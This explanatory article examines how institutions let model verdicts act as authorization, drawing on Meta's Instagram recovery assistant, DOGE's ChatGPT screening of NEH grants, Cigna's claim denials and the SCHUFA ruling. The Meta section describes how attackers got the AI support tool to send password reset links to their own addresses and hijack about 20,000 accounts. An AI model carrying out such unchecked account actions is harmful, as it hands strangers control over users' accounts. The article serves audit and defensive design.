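# Treating a Model's Output as Authorization in Institutional Workflows

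## How a model's verdict becomes an institution's decision

Banks, benefit agencies, employers and online platforms make many small decisions about people: whether to open an account, release a payment, cancel a grant, or let someone who has lost a password back in. For decades, clerks or fixed rules in computer programs made these decisions. Institutions now hand a growing share of them to machine-learning models. Some of these models are classifiers, which sort cases into categories or score them. Others are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write replies to requests in ordinary language. In some workflows, a person or a further test checks the model's output before the institution acts on it. In others, the output goes straight to the software that moves the money or changes the account.

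Acting on a model's output without human review can be reasonable. Spam filters work this way, and when one makes a mistake, the user usually just has to check the junk folder. Whether it is reasonable in a given case depends on the action and on the system around the model, and judging this requires distinguishing several things that people conflate in everyday speech.

### Verdict, authorization and execution

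A *verdict* is what a model outputs about a case, such as a score, a match, a yes or no, or a recommendation. *Evidence* is whatever bears on how the institution should decide the case, such as an applicant's documents or an account's history. *Authorization* is the institution's decision that an act may go ahead, which must be made by someone or something entitled to make it. *Execution* is carrying out the act.

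Suppose a company uses a model to check invoices, and the model's verdict on one invoice is a score of 0.93 for being genuine. A finance officer looks at the score, the purchase order and the supplier's record, and approves payment. The approval is the authorization, and the score is one piece of evidence for it. The payment system then sends the money. If the company removes the officer and sets the system to pay every invoice that scores above 0.9, the score becomes the authorization, although the model is no more accurate than before.

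Whoever chose the 0.9 threshold still authorized something. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary of security terms lists about a dozen definitions of *authorization*. One covers a single request: "verifying that a requested action or service is approved for a specific entity". Another covers a senior official's decision to let a whole system operate and to accept the risk that comes with it. An institution can likewise approve a class of acts in advance and use a model's verdict to identify which acts belong to it. Problems arise when nobody gave that approval, or when the system performs acts that the approving official never had in mind.

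Authorization, or permission for an action to go ahead, also differs from authentication, which NIST defines as "verifying the identity of a user, process, or device". An employee who logs in with her own password has proved who she is, but she still may not approve her own expenses.

A model can approve a case that the institution should have refused (a *false accept*) or refuse one that it should have approved (a *false reject*). In account recovery, a false accept hands the account to a stranger, and a false reject leaves the owner locked out. If the model gives a score, the institution picks a *threshold*, the minimum score a case needs to pass. Raising the threshold lets in fewer strangers but turns away more owners. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the model separates owners from strangers perfectly.

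An *agent* is a language model that can act through software tools. Its output can itself be a command to issue a refund or change a setting. Unless the designers add a step between the command and the system that carries it out, the model's decision takes effect as soon as the model outputs it.

### The Instagram recovery tool

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had a false-reject problem. Krebs on Security (2026), the journalist Brian Krebs's site, quoted another security blog on Instagram's "notoriously poor human support infrastructure", which could leave the owner of a valuable account waiting weeks to get back in. Automation looked like the remedy, and Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) announced that the company was testing an AI support assistant on Facebook. It also reported that Meta's success rate in recovering hacked accounts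 had risen by more than 30%, in relative terms, in the US and Canada that year.

In March 2026 Meta released the assistant in every country where its AI was available. Meta (2026) promised that the assistant would resolve account problems from start to finish, typically responding in under five seconds, and listed password resets among its tasks. The assistant would take most direct actions only on Facebook at first, and on Instagram later. But Meta had already started offering it to people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram, in selected cases in the US and Canada.

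The failure was in High Touch Support, Meta's AI-assisted tool for helping people locked out of Instagram regain access. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* traces the tool to the March launch. Meta described the failure in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, and in matching words to Maine's attorney general. A person could ask the tool to email a password reset link. The tool should have sent the link only to an address already on the account, but it would send it to an address with no earlier connection to the account. A stranger who received the link could set a new password and log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

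Attackers used the flaw to take over prominent accounts. Krebs on Security reported that the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force briefly showed pro-Iranian images and messages. Other attackers targeted short usernames, which sell for high prices on underground markets.

According to Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach occurred on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May, and users were notified on 19 June. The entry lists 20,225 people affected, including 30 Maine residents.

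Meta treats its total of 20,225 as an upper bound, although an early report, this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, gave it as "at least" 20,225. SecurityWeek explains that Meta counted users whose passwords had been reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. Some of them may have been recovering their own accounts.

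The count is an upper bound on takeovers, but not on links sent to the wrong person. If an account's owner had two-factor authentication, the system could send a stranger a link without the case being counted. MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) reported that attackers appeared to get past two-factor authentication in some cases. If they did, the count is too low even as a bound on takeovers. Better evidence suggests they did not. Meta wrote that the extra protection kept intruders out, and the attackers who published the method said the same, even though they had good reason to exaggerate what it could do.

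### A bug or an untrustworthy chatbot?

Meta said the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed "a bug in a separate code path", which failed to compare the address that the requester supplied with the address on file. Under this explanation, the AI was almost incidental, and the remedy is to fix the comparison. Meta promised to do that before relaunching the tool, and to review similar recovery processes across its platforms.

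A day before that letter, the security technologist Bruce Schneier had blamed the chatbot. *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026) grants that Meta had probably blocked this particular tactic, but argues that many others remain, that "they cannot be blocked as a class", and that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for this use. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, said in the Krebs on Security report that attackers have long talked human support staff into handing over accounts, and that chatbots are open to the same kind of persuasion.

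The public record of the events in April and May fits Meta's explanation better. The attackers did not need clever wording. The programmer Simon Willison, who often writes about attacks on language models, thought the case hardly counted as one. He was struck that Meta had connected a support chatbot to its systems with the power to skip the entire recovery process (Willison, 2026).

Still, the claim that the tool "functioned as intended" is not very reassuring. If it did, its designers intended it to accept an address from a stranger, pass it along, and rely on a later step to block the request. No later step did. The assistant's output was at most a request for a reset, but the rest of the system treated it as approved.

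If Schneier is instead right that someone will always find a way to persuade a chatbot to comply, comparing addresses matters even more, because the result does not depend on the conversation. Ordinary code compares the address on file with the one in the request and refuses if they differ. On either account, the process went from request to act without a fixed check that the model could not waive.

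Such a check was already established practice, as NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) show, although they cover government systems and so do not bind Meta. Under the guidelines, a service that recovers accounts by sending a code must send it to a recovery address that the account holder set up and the service verified beforehand. Every recovery must also trigger a notice to the contact addresses stored in the account.

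The words "verified beforehand" are important. A news report that Schneier quotes describes a video in which the assistant sent a code to the attacker's address and accepted the same code back. Although this looks like authentication, it proved only that the requester controlled a mailbox they had just supplied. It did not establish whether the mailbox had anything to do with the account.

Meta and Schneier disagree mainly over people whose old address no longer works. A strict comparison refuses all of them, including genuine owners, who are among the people a recovery tool is meant to help. Helping them requires other evidence of ownership. NIST's approach is largely to arrange that evidence in advance, for instance with a recovery code that the user keeps on paper or a trusted associate who can receive one. If a platform has arranged nothing and leaves the assistant to judge who sounds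 like the owner, Schneier's objection applies fully, because ordinary code then has no stored fact to compare against.

### From one error to an institutional failure

Any recovery process will sometimes send a reset link to the wrong person. Four conditions turned this particular error into an institutional failure: nothing else could stop the reset, the error repeated at scale, the system did not use the evidence that weighed against the request, and discovery was slow. Because these conditions compound, the number of people harmed is roughly the number of wrong approvals per day, multiplied by the share that nothing else stops and by the number of days until somebody notices.

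On accounts with two-factor authentication, the faulty system could still send a stranger the reset link, but the stranger could not log in. Krebs on Security judged that even a code sent by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have blocked the attack. The second factor was an *independent check*, meaning a test that can stop the act and does not rest on the same evidence, method or presentation as the test before it. It was independent because resetting the password did not give the stranger access to the owner's phone. Meta had made two-factor authentication optional, however, so the link alone was enough to get into the accounts of users who had not turned it on. Accountants use separation of duties to avoid giving one party this much control. Under that rule, no single party may both propose and approve a sensitive act, or both approve it and carry it out.

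Software differs most from the clerk it replaces in scale. A clerk who falls for a trick makes one mistake, and the next clerk may not fall for it, but a missing check in software can be exploited by everyone who finds it. The 20,225 accounts average about 460 a day over the 44 days from 17 April to 31 May. The actual daily numbers were probably far less even, because the method began to spread on several Telegram channels only on 31 May, and MacRumors describes takeovers climbing once it was public.

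Meta's own records held evidence against these requests, starting with the email address on file, and may have held more. In its March announcement, Meta had described newer AI systems that prevented an account takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which looks harmless alone. Meta did not say in its letter to Nebraska whether any such system examined the resets that High Touch Support set off. Meta does seem to have considered the requester's apparent location, which is trivial to fake but which, according to MacRumors, it treated as a sign of ownership. A notice to the stored addresses, of the kind NIST requires, also gives the owner, the one person who knows for certain whether a request is genuine, a chance to object.

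Meta discovered the problem six weeks after the first date in the Maine filing. The delay may have been longer, since 404 Media, which broke the story, reported that hackers had known of the flaw since March. On the day Meta found out, it disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding links. Most of the harm therefore occurred before anyone at the company noticed, so time to detection is worth measuring separately. People who had lost their accounts knew the system had made a mistake and could have alerted Meta sooner, but the support channel open to them was that same system. They told reporters that they had no way to take the problem to a human being, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*.

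## Finding the points where a model already decides

Meta found the gap in its recovery tool after attackers had been using it for weeks. An institution can look for such gaps beforehand by starting from acts that are hard to undo, such as sending money, closing an account or cancelling a grant, and tracing each one back to the evidence behind it. This is safer than starting from a list of the models the institution runs, which tends to miss scoring features inside purchased software and will certainly miss the employee who pastes case notes into a chatbot and copies the answer into a spreadsheet.

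### Tracing an act back to its evidence

The auditor picks one act and asks what the person or program that carried it out needed before going ahead. A payment program, for instance, may need a status field that reads "approved". Who or what set that field, and what did they rely on? The tracing continues until it reaches something that nobody in the chain produced, such as a supplier's invoice or a patient's medical record. Each step at which one party relies on another's output is a link, and at each link the auditor asks:

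1. If this verdict alone were wrong, would the act still happen?
2. Who can refuse?
3. What do they see when they decide?
4. How often do they refuse?
5. How long do they take?

A "yes" to the first question means that the verdict works as an authorization, whatever the institution calls it. A test is a better guide to this than a process diagram, which shows the checks that somebody intended. The auditor introduces a known error at that link, blocks execution at the last step, and sees how far the case gets. Everything downstream should respond to the error as it normally would. If a model misreads an amount and a second program then checks the model's figure, both will pass the case, and a test that corrupts only one of them will miss this.

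The other questions establish whether anyone could really have stopped the act. A reviewer can stop it only if a refusal has an effect, so the auditor should try refusing in the software rather than trust the job description. What reviewers see also limits the errors they can catch. Someone who reads only the model's summary may notice an odd summary, but not a plausible one that misdescribes the file.

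Logs usually include the override rate (the share of a model's verdicts that reviewers reverse) and the time spent on each case. If reviewers reverse only one verdict in 500, the model may be excellent, or they may have stopped checking because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict. Planting errors among the cases helps distinguish the two. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 planted errors, a low override rate on ordinary cases suggests that the model is accurate. Review times are less ambiguous, because reviewers who average fifteen seconds on a file that takes four minutes to read are not basing their decisions on the file.

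The answers often show that *formal authority*, held by the person whose signature the act requires, has separated from *effective authority*, held by whoever's judgment settles the matter. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole drew much the same distinction in 1997, between formal and "real" authority. In their account, the two can separate without anyone breaking a rule, because a manager who knows less about a case than a subordinate will often do best to accept the subordinate's proposal. A manager is in the same position when a model has processed all the files and the manager has read none.

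### A supplier invoice, link by link

Suppose a company uses a model to read suppliers' invoices, match them to its orders and mark them "approved". An audit that starts from the bank transfer and works back might find the following.

| Link | What happens | Who can refuse, and what they see |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | The bank pays every item in the company's payment file | The bank, which sees a payee, an account number and an amount |
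| Release | The treasurer releases about 400 payments every Friday | The treasurer, who sees the number of payments and the total |
| Approval | The model sets the invoice's status to "approved" | A manager, who sees the invoice, but only if it exceeds $10,000 |
| Match | The model compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record | Nobody |
| Reading | The model extracts the supplier, amount, order number and bank account from a PDF | Nobody |

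The treasurer has formal authority over the whole batch. According to the logs, she spends about two minutes on it, or 0.3 seconds per payment, and has not refused a batch in a year. She could hardly catch a wrong payment from what she sees, because an error of a few thousand dollars barely changes the total. So in practice, the model's approval determines whether an invoice of up to $10,000 is paid.

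Tracing specific errors through the chain shows where it is weak. Suppose the model misreads $1,200 on an invoice as $7,200. The purchase order has the right amount, so ordinary code that compared the two figures would stop the payment. In this company the model makes the comparison itself, and it might accept the higher figure because a note on the invoice mentions a price increase.

Even if the model reads everything correctly, the invoice may come from a fraudster who has copied a real supplier's paperwork and put in a different bank account. Purchase orders and delivery records do not contain account numbers, so the match would succeed and the company would pay the fraudster. A more accurate model would not help, because the system accepts the bank account from the person making the request, just as Instagram's accepted the email address.

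The company doesn't need a person to read every invoice. It could take account numbers only from its own supplier records and have ordinary code compare the amounts. Its finance director could then sign a policy that lets the model approve matched invoices below a stated sum. The model would still approve most invoices on its own, but someone entitled to approve that class of payments would have authorized this, knowing which errors could get through. The auditor should also find out how the model became able to set the status field. It may run under a clerk's login, with inherited permissions that nobody decided to give it.

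### The humanities grants

The treasurer in the example could refuse but never did. In a real US government case, the official whose name was on the decision did object, but the objection didn't change the outcome.

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for books, archives, exhibitions and research. In early April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 of its grants, worth over $100 million. On 7 May 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. NEH*, a federal court in Manhattan declared the terminations unlawful. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, the judge, McMahon (2026), reconstructed the events from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, in enough detail to trace each step that led to the terminations.

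Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office that President Trump created in January 2025 to cut spending, wrote the termination notices, added the typed signature of NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, and sent the notices from an address outside the agency. They worked from a list that one of them, Justin Fox, had prepared. The list drew on spreadsheets that marked grants "Yes" or "No" for a connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), with a one-line reason for each.

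Some of those markings came from NEH's own staff, who had rated grants as high, medium, low or "not applicable". Fox then looked for more grants to terminate among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh looked at the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, for recordings of Boston Pops concerts, and for an edition of the inscribed laws of ancient Rome. Because Fox used this check on grants the staff had already cleared, it could only add grants to the termination list.

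By law, the NEH's chairperson makes its grants and in most cases must first receive a recommendation from a council that includes 26 private citizens. The law also makes the chairperson responsible for judging whether a grantee has kept to the purposes of an award, and it gives DOGE no role. In practice, McDonald received DOGE's lists without being told that ChatGPT had produced many of the reasons. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare the grants whose stated reason showed no DEI component, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. McDonald later testified that he had been the final decider. McMahon did not accept this, partly because McDonald could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not.

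The override rate would not have revealed the problem, because it had long been low. According to Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, NEH's chairs had accepted the council's recommendations more than 90% of the time because they trusted the peer reviewers. But those chairs could reject a recommendation and have their decision stand, and their advisers had examined the proposals.

If ChatGPT answered "yes", that a grant related to DEI, that was enough to end the grant. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep, and neither Fox nor the government produced an example of Fox disagreeing with ChatGPT's reason and sparing the grant. But a "no" offered little protection. About 1,477 grants were on DOGE's lists to cancel, and McMahon counted 1,057 that ended solely because of the DEI label. DOGE cancelled the other roughly 400 without that label because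 the Biden administration had awarded them, and only about 40 of that administration's grants survived. For many of ChatGPT's stranger verdicts, a correct answer would probably have changed the reason in the spreadsheet but not the outcome.

This matters for reading the judgment, which people could easily take for a ruling against deciding by chatbot. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out the three grounds that decided the case:

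- The government penalized grantees for views it disliked, which the First Amendment forbids.
- It sorted grants by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics, which violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection.
- DOGE had no legal authority to choose which grants to end.

The third ground would apply just as well if Fox had read every application himself. AI matters to the first because the government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any sorting by viewpoint. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", because DOGE had picked the tool, written the question, set the criterion and then adopted the answers wholesale. In the equal protection ruling, McMahon treated ChatGPT's one-line reasons as evidence, since hundreds of them relied on a grant's connection with a particular race, sex or other protected trait. Fox's own list of search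 terms, which included "gay" and "tribal", supported the same conclusion, as did his testimony that he agreed with ChatGPT's reasons. McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred what Fox wanted and supplied it, which is plausible given how chatbots behave, but no part of the ruling depends on it.

The court ordered the government to rescind the notices but did not require it to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, one of the two lawsuits the court decided together.

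An auditor who started from NEH's official records would have missed ChatGPT. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision, and none of them mentioned ChatGPT. The evidence came from about 3,700 more documents and from testimony, after the court ordered the government to fill gaps in the record.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Review times were the revealing evidence in an older case involving much simpler software. In March 2023 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported on PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), the US health insurer Cigna's system for checking claims. PxDx checked the patient's diagnosis against a list of those for which Cigna considered the billed test or treatment justified. If the diagnosis was not on the list, a company doctor signed the denial.

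ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting 50 denials took about ten seconds and that the doctors did not open the patients' files. Because the doctors signed in batches, the average doesn't show how long anyone thought about a particular claim, but 100 hours is too little time to read 300,000 claims.

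Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx was simple code matching, not AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that it did not deny anyone care because the review came after treatment. The last point is true, but the patient could still end up with the bill.

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the signature on a Cigna denial was supposed to represent a judgment about the individual patient. Without that requirement, Cigna would have had a better defence of the system than the one it gave. If competent doctors draw up the list, and a mismatch really does settle whether the insurer owes money, a second doctor adds little by looking at each mismatch. Cigna could then have treated the list as the authorization and openly described the denials as automatic. Cigna also could not count on patients'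 appeals to make up for the missing review. When it considered adding one more procedure to the system, it expected only about 5% of those refused to appeal, according to ProPublica.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. One of the surviving claims was based on the wording of the insurance plans, which said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. The patients argued that a director who merely signs what PxDx has produced does not make that decision. When deciding whether to dismiss a claim, a court takes the patients' allegations as true, so the ruling did not establish how Cigna's doctors had worked.

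### When a score counts as the decision

European law has had to settle a similar question about who makes the decision when a model produces a number and a person or another company acts on it. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. On a narrow reading, companies could avoid the article by having one firm calculate the score and another send the refusal.

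SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it worked, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that only the lenders made decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21.

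The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. Article 22 applies when three conditions hold together:

1. There is a decision, a word that the court read broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's calculation did.
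3. It has legal or similarly significant effects. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case.

The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as an automated decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation it did not have, while the agency that had the explanation would owe her nothing under the rules on such decisions. The government's argument about ChatGPT would have opened a similar gap, because DOGE could have attributed the classification to the tool, leaving nobody responsible for it.

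"Draws strongly" is close to the audit's test for effective authority, but not identical. The audit tests whether a wrong verdict would get through in a particular case, whereas the court looked at how lenders generally use the score. Article 22 also covers only decisions about people, so it does not apply to an invoice from a company, however much money the model releases.

As adopted in 2016, the article allows an institution to make automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorizes them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the institution relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

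In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 of the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. The draft would recast the article as a list of permitted automated decisions and clarify that such a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. The 2016 wording applies unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt the proposal. The United Kingdom, which kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, has already gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with rules that allow most significant automated decisions if safeguards are in place, but keeps stricter limits for sensitive data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement".

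A lender can use scores and stay outside the EU rule if its staff genuinely decide. Europe's data protection authorities say in their guidance that a token gesture does not count, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and should consider all the relevant data. A lender that relies on this should be able to identify applicants with poor scores whom its staff accepted, and show records of what the staff looked at before accepting them.

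## Working out what wrong verdicts will cost

An audit will usually find several acts that go ahead on a model's verdict alone. Before changing any of them, the designer needs to estimate what wrong verdicts will cost. If errors cost little, a second check may cost more than it saves, and the money would do more good in a workflow where errors are ruinous. Vendors tend to offer the model's accuracy, which is a poor guide to what its errors will cost.

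### How a 98% accurate model gets most of its flags wrong

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000,000 claims a year, and 1% of them are fraudulent. Its model flags 95% of the fraudulent claims and, by mistake, 2% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fraudulent claims and 19,800 of the 990,000 honest ones. Only 32% of the 29,300 flags are right. If the insurer automatically refused every flagged claim, it would refuse about two honest claims for each fraudulent one.

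In general, if *b* is the base rate (the share of all cases that really are fraudulent), *c* the share of frauds the model catches and *f* the share of honest cases it flags:

share of flags that are right = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The share of flags that are right depends as much on the base rate as on the model. If 10% of claims were fraudulent, 84% of the same model's flags would be right. If half were fraudulent, the figure would be 98%. A vendor might well use a test set that is half frauds, to have enough of them to measure. An insurer with a much lower fraud rate would then find that more of its flags were wrong than the test suggested.

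Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. The model is right about 979,700 of the million claims, or 98%, but a program that approved every claim would be right about 99%.

The model is much more accurate on the claims it doesn't flag. Of these 970,700 claims, only 500 are fraudulent, about one in 1,900. The insurer could reasonably let the model pay unflagged claims by itself and have people read the 29,300 flagged files. Institutions therefore need to decide separately for each type of verdict whether a model may act alone, because a model accurate enough to approve claims can be far too inaccurate to reject them.

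### Searches, repeated tries and attackers

A low error rate can also mislead when one case gives the model many chances to be wrong. In face recognition, for example, verification compares a face with one claimed identity, as when a phone checks that its user is the owner. Identification searches a whole database for the face, so a single search has many chances to produce a false match.

NIST's one-to-one comparison tests use a default false match rate of one in a million, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, so one in a million pairs of different people is wrongly matched. If an institution keeps that setting and searches a database of 10 million faces, each search returns about 10 false candidates, whether or not the person is in the database.

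For searches, NIST therefore uses a different measure, the share of searches that return a wrong person when the right one is not in the database. NIST (2019) defines this rate as a function of both database size and threshold. The best systems do well on it. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found when one search in 1,000 produced a false match. In a database of 10 million faces, limiting false matches to one search in 1,000 would require a false match rate of about one in 10 billion per comparison, 10,000 times stricter than the one-to-one default. NIST's largest test is about this size, with 12 million identities, according to IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor that took part.

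Even with only one false match per 1,000 searches, most matches can be wrong. Suppose a bank searches 100,000 applicants against a list of known fraudsters, and 50 of the applicants are on it. The search finds nearly all 50 and wrongly matches about 100 others, so about two in three matches are wrong. A match is therefore a reason to investigate further, and police who treated one as proof have arrested the wrong person.

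An attacker can create the same problem by trying repeatedly. If a system wrongly accepts 1% of attempts, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the attacker gets in at least once 63% of the time. Allowing only three tries reduces this to 3%. Switching to a model that makes a tenth as many errors, but still allowing 100 tries, reduces it only to 9.5%.

A limit on each account is not enough, though, because someone with three tries on each of 10,000 stolen accounts can expect to enter about 300 of them. Card thieves do something similar, using automated tools to test stolen or guessed card details until some work. Axios' *Minute by minute*, an article sponsored by the card network Visa, put the losses from such attacks at $1.1 billion a year.

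The 63% figure assumes that the tries are independent, which is rarely exactly true. Sending the same photograph to the same model 100 times will usually produce the same refusal each time. An attacker who changes the photograph after each refusal and learns from the results may do better than the formula predicts.

Attackers also make the measured error rate less reliable. A test measures the average over the cases that somebody collected, but attackers look for unusual inputs that the model gets wrong, then reuse them and tell others. Suppose a model wrongly approved one refund request in 10,000 during testing. A company that receives 100,000 requests a month should expect to pay 10 wrong refunds a month. If a fraud ring then finds a type of doctored receipt that always passes and submits 500 of them in one month, the company should expect to pay 510 that month.

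Ordinary tests can miss flaws that attackers can exploit, as Meta's recovery tool shows. The tool didn't compare addresses. Genuine owners asking for a reset link would seldom have exposed this flaw, but attackers who knew of it could rely on it. An institution should keep separate error rates for ordinary cases and for cases designed to fool the system, and should not average them.

### When another check pays for itself

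With an error rate in hand, the designer can compare the cost of a further check with the loss it prevents. Without the check, each case carries an expected loss equal to the chance of an error multiplied by what the error costs. The check removes the share of that loss that it catches. It pays when:

catch rate × chance of error × loss per error > cost of the check

Suppose a company's model wrongly approves 0.2% of the 50,000 invoices it handles each month, at an average loss of $4,000 each. These errors cost $400,000 a month. A reviewer who costs $6 an invoice and catches 70% of the errors would save $5.60 per invoice, slightly less than the review costs. But if the largest tenth of the invoices accounts for 80% of the loss, reviewing only those would save $44.80 per invoice reviewed, assuming the same catch rate.

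| Invoices reviewed | Cost of review | Loss prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | $300,000 | $280,000 | −$20,000 |
| Largest 5,000 | $30,000 | $224,000 | +$194,000 |
| Other 45,000 | $270,000 | $56,000 | −$214,000 |

The company should review the large invoices and let the model approve the rest. If the error rate is the same for invoices of every size and the company loses the full amount of each wrong one, the cutoff is about $4,300, where $6 equals 70% of 0.2% of the invoice.

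These inputs are never known exactly. If the company estimated its error rate by auditing 1,000 invoices and finding two mistakes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.7%. Reviewing every invoice becomes worthwhile at just over 0.21%, so the audit can't show whether the company should do it. The case for reviewing only the largest tenth depends much less on the exact rate, because that review would still save money if errors were seven times rarer than estimated. The catch rate is also uncertain. It must be the share of this model's errors that the reviewer catches, which will be lower if the reviewer and the model tend to fail on the same cases.

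A fixed dividing line also lets fraudsters avoid review by billing for slightly less. The company can guard against this by reviewing a random sample of the smaller invoices too. A 2% sample costs $5,400 a month and directly prevents only about $1,100 of loss, so it fails the rule as written. But it also gives the company an up-to-date error rate and a chance to notice a new fraud early.

One of the rule's more serious gaps is that it counts only the losses its user chooses to enter, and institutions tend to enter their own. For an insurer such as Cigna, wrongly refusing a claim saves money unless the patient appeals, and Cigna expected few appeals. If only the insurer's losses are counted, checking refusals would never be worth the expense. Including the patient's loss can justify checking them.

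Some harms don't belong in the calculation because they violate legal rights. Where Article 22 of the GDPR entitles a person to human intervention, the institution can't withhold it just because it costs more than it saves. The NEH's cancellations would have been unlawful even if DOGE had shown that sorting grants by viewpoint was cheap. These rights limit which workflows the institution may use, and the rule can only help choose among those that remain.

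Averages also obscure rare, enormous losses. Suppose each invoice carries a one in 10 million chance that the model approves a fraudulent $40 million payment. This adds $4 to the expected loss per invoice, which looks manageable. But at 600,000 invoices a year, the company faces about a 6% annual chance of a loss that might bankrupt it. No realistic audit sample would contain such a case, so the company couldn't reliably estimate its probability either.

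### Caps, delays and reversals

An institution that cannot estimate how often a rare error will happen can still limit its losses, most simply with a cap. If a company lets a model issue refunds of up to $200 each and $10,000 a day in total, and somebody reconciles the accounts every week, the most it can lose before anyone looks is $70,000. That holds for any error rate and any attacker, provided ordinary code enforces the limits and the model cannot raise them. Both limits are necessary, because with only the $200 limit, an attacker could ask for 10,000 refunds.

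A delay gives someone time to object. A company might hold the first payment to a new bank account for three days and tell the supplier about the change, using the contact details already on file. If suppliers report half of the fraudulent changes in time, the expected loss halves. A delay doesn't reduce the loss if nobody learns anything new during it. Delays also inconvenience honest suppliers, so they suit unusual acts, such as a change of account, better than routine ones.

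When an error can be reversed, the loss to enter in the rule is the part the institution fails to recover, plus the cost of recovering the rest. Suppose the company with the invoices recovers 75% of what it wrongly pays, at a cost of $100 per error. The average loss per error falls from $4,000 to $1,100, so a $6 review of an average invoice prevents only $1.54 of loss. Reviewing the largest tenth of invoices is still worthwhile, because an error there costs $32,000 on average before recovery and $8,100 after it.

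People often call an act reversible when they can reverse only the record of it. A platform can return a hijacked account to its owner, but the intruder has already read the messages. An agency can reinstate a cancelled grant, but by then the project may have lost its staff. A designer should find out from past cases how much the institution has recovered and how long it took.

### Two thresholds and a referral zone

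An institution can use a model's score, as well as the amount at stake, to decide which cases deserve a further check. A single threshold treats a case just above it like a case far above it, so the institution can set two instead. It then lets the model accept cases at one end of the scale and refuse them at the other, and refers those between the two thresholds, in the *referral zone*, for a further check.

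The costs determine where the thresholds go. Suppose a bank loses $500 when it opens an account for a fraudster and $50 when it turns away an honest customer, and a further check costs $5 and is always right. Accepting an applicant who has a 1% chance of being a fraudster loses the bank $5 on average, the same as the cost of the check, so the bank should let the model accept anyone below 1%. Refusing an applicant who has a 90% chance of being a fraudster also loses $5 on average, because one such applicant in 10 is honest. The bank should therefore refuse anyone above 90% without a further check, and refer everyone from 1% to 90% for one.

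If the check cost $40, the zone would shrink to between 8% and 20%, and at about $45 it would vanish. This calculation works only if the scores are accurate probabilities. A fraud score of 0.9 implies a 90% chance of fraud only if about nine in ten past cases with that score turned out to be fraudulent.

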